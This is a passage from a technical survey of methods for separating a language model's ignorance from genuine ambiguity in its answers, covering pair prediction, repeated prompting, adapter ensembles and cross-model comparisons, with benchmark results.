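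The proof is more convincing than the benchmark, because Wikipedia mentions are a doubtful measure of knowledge. A model that always answers "Elsa" diverges enormously from the 0.67 and 0.33 target, even though its answer is right and it may also know about Anna. The benchmark score therefore can't distinguish ignorance from a fixed preference among right answers, and such a preference may account for some of the collapse.

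In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by simulating their test cases. One of their memos describes a company's finances but leaves out some factors that decide whether it defaults, so they can calculate the exact probability of default, 12.3%. They compared 16 current models, giving each one 25 solved examples with every test case. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in simulated peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 came closest in credit risk and in audits for hidden messages. They also point out that calibration is a weak test, because a model that gave every company the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything from the memos.

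Ambiguity can make a model look either too uncertain or too certain. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that when a question has several right answers, correct responses get higher uncertainty scores, closer to those of wrong responses. Underspecified questions lower the scores instead, because a model may settle on one interpretation and answer it consistently. No fixed adjustment for ambiguity could correct both errors.

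Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, have language models find the ambiguous phrases in a question, write possible clarifications, and answer each clarified version. They then split the entropy of the answers as in an ensemble, except that the clarifications vary and the model stays fixed. The disagreement term therefore measures ambiguity rather than ignorance. For "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", much of the uncertainty would disappear once the city is named. The remaining term still mixes ignorance with any variety of right answers that clarification can't remove. In a conversation, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also moves, since the model can ask which city the user means. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites the argument that a simple split between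 the two breaks down in such settings.

### Predicting a second answer

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, change the training data. For each question x, they collect two answers, y₁ and y₂, drawn independently from the true distribution, for example by asking two people. They train one model on the usual log loss for the pair:

−log p(y₁, y₂ | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | y₁, x)

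For a language model, this only requires putting the question and both answers in one sequence. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone and the second from the question and the first answer.

A model that already has the right distribution gains nothing from seeing y₁, because the two answers are independent. If it cannot distinguish between questions with different answers, however, y₁ helps to show which kind of question it is facing. Johnson and colleagues compare this to a student who copies from a neighbour. They measure the change for an answer y in two ways:

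V(y | x) = p(y | x) · [p(y | y, x) − p(y | x)]

C(y | x) = p(y | x) / p(y | y, x)

Here p(y | y, x) is the probability that the second answer is y, given that the first was y. The diabetes questions now give different results, provided the model has learned that everyone gives the same answer to the hormone question:

| | Insulin | Metformin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability after seeing the same answer | 1 | 0.5 |
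| V | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 |

For the coin of unknown bias, where one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, V is 1/12, which is the variance of a flat distribution over the coin's bias.

The general theorem requires the model to be calibrated on pairs, meaning that among all questions with the same joint prediction, each pair of answers occurs as often as predicted. V then equals the average squared difference between the model's probability for y and the true probability. The rate of answers that the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average of the ratio C. Both results hold on average over questions with the same joint prediction, so they guarantee nothing about any single answer.

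The guarantee requires the two answers to be independent, so two web pages that copied the same source would not qualify. It also requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the training questions, so it does not cover out-of-distribution inputs. When outcomes are yes or no, Johnson and colleagues can correct a poorly calibrated model with a separate set of paired answers, without assuming anything about the form of the true distribution.

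Duplicating a single answer does not work, because the model would learn that the second answer always equals the first, and V would be 0.25 for metformin as well as for insulin. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) makes this point for regression, where training on duplicates recovers only the total uncertainty. Using more than two answers per question gives more information about the second-order distribution. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues prove that the error from using k answers instead of the full distribution shrinks as 1/√k.

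### Tests on ambiguous photographs and digits of π

Johnson and colleagues' most precise test uses photographs from CIFAR-10, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task is to predict what fraction of people choose each label. A harder version adds classes and scrambles the centre of each image. The table compares each method's reported error variance with its actual squared error.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder task | Actual, harder task |
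|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with spectral normalisation | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

On the harder task, the ensemble's error nearly tripled while its uncertainty estimate stayed the same, as one would expect if the members share most of their errors. Pair prediction's uncertainty estimate followed the change closely. But the comparison does not show how well pair prediction works with only two labels per image, because training drew a random pair from more than 50 labels each time.

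A second test used a language model with 19 million parameters, trained on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Any true statement about the digit counted as correct, such as one giving its name, its spelling or whether it is even. Early digits appeared often in training and later ones rarely. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the statement that it is spelled S-E-V-E-N had a C of 0.094. "That is spelled with 5 letters" had 0.28 and "That's an even number" had 0.53. If all ten digits are equally likely, the chances that these statements are true are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so C was nearly right for each. It was less accurate for statements that the digit is six, at 0.25 to 0.29 instead of 0.1.

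Across 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was usually no higher than the theorem allows. Filtering by C also limited false statements about as well as, or better than, filtering by probability or by groups of equivalent answers. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 for some malformed sentences. The model had never seen such sentences as first answers, so its predictions after them were unreliable.

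These results show that one set of weights can express ignorance, so Glazunov and Zarras's claim that this requires Bayesian inference over the parameters is too strong. The theorems of Bengs and colleagues don't rule this out, because they concern losses on single outcomes and this loss uses pairs. But the probability of one answer is still not enough to express ignorance. C compares two probabilities from the same model, one before and one after it is given the answer.

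The method also depends on having many different questions. A model trained only to generate photographs has, in effect, one question, and any two independent photographs are answers to it. Once the model had fitted the overall distribution, seeing one photograph would not help it predict the next, so a pair predictor would learn to report no uncertainty. This would happen whether it was trained on a hundred photographs or a million, so the error from a small training set would not appear in V or C.

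### Putting an answer back into the prompt

Paired answers are expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for the same effect in ordinary language models. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, start from prompts such as "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one continuation, and "Vänern is", which has many. They take a few likely next tokens and, for each, build a new prompt from the original text, the token and the original text again. If the model then repeats the token confidently, they count this as a sign of ignorance. They score each original prompt by the lowest entropy among the new predictions.

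One study used a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution of the next token, which is unknown. When LLaMA 7B was uncertain and LLaMA 65B was confident, the study labelled the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. Repeated prompting predicted these labels better than chance. Simple classifiers using the smaller model's internal state reached an AUROC above 90% on Wikipedia text, and above 80% when transferred to other kinds of text such as code. A limitation of these labels is that anything neither model knows counts as aleatoric.

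In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a related test that measures how much a model's answer changes when an answer is placed in the prompt. Tomov and colleagues included it in their benchmark, under the name "repeated prompting", because it was designed for questions with several right answers. It scored 53 to 60% on MAQA, almost the same as semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues argue that the test relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading text.

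In pair prediction, Johnson and colleagues train the model to treat the first answer as an independent sample from the truth. An ordinary model isn't trained this way, so it may repeat a statement because documents often repeat themselves, or because it has learned to agree with its users. It may also ignore a correct statement that conflicts with what it learned. In all these cases, how much its prediction changes reflects habits of copying as well as ignorance.

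### Ensembles of language models

Bayesian methods would measure disagreement among plausible settings of the model's parameters. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that mutual information between the answer and the parameters has no tractable estimator for models of the size it studies. The paper instead uses a variance, with an approximation that treats uncertainty as equal in every direction of parameter space. The approximation omits which parameters the training data determined well, which is the information a posterior is supposed to provide.

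An approach that needs less computation is to vary only a small addition to the model. Low-rank adaptation freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. One can train several such adapters from different starting points, or train one and fit a Laplace approximation to its weights. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists ensembles of this kind among the ways to measure a language model's uncertainty. The adapters' predictions can differ on questions the fine-tuning data left open, but because all the adapters share W, an error learned in the original training is likely to appear in every member.

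*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) avoids training extra models. At each position, it mixes the internal states of a model's last few layers in random proportions, predicts the next token from each mixture, and averages the predictions. It then uses the entropies of these averages to estimate epistemic uncertainty for the sentence. The entropy of an average does not separate ignorance from variety, as the two-coin example showed, so any separation has to come from the later steps, which include training on labelled errors.

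Different language models can serve as separately trained members of an ensemble. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses a small group of models of similar size and measures epistemic uncertainty as the similarity among answers from the same model minus the similarity among answers from different models. Suppose similarity is the chance that two answers agree. If three models each always name a different hormone, the similarity is 1 within models and 0 between them, so the difference is 1. If three models all spread their answers about medication as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.38 both within and between models, so the difference is 0. This measure can detect a model that is consistently wrong, which semantic entropy cannot.

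The MIT article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a method of this kind that also adds the model's own inconsistency to the score. Across ten tasks, including question answering and mathematics, the combined score identified unreliable answers better than other measures. By contrast, Tomov and colleagues' ensemble of three different models scored 50 to 51% on MAQA. The two results may be compatible, since mathematics problems usually have one right answer, and the same ensemble reached 85 to 87% on TriviaQA. When several answers are right, models from different companies may tend to give different ones. If one always names metformin and another always names a sulfonylurea, the gap is as large as it was for the three hormones, although both models may have learned all the drugs.
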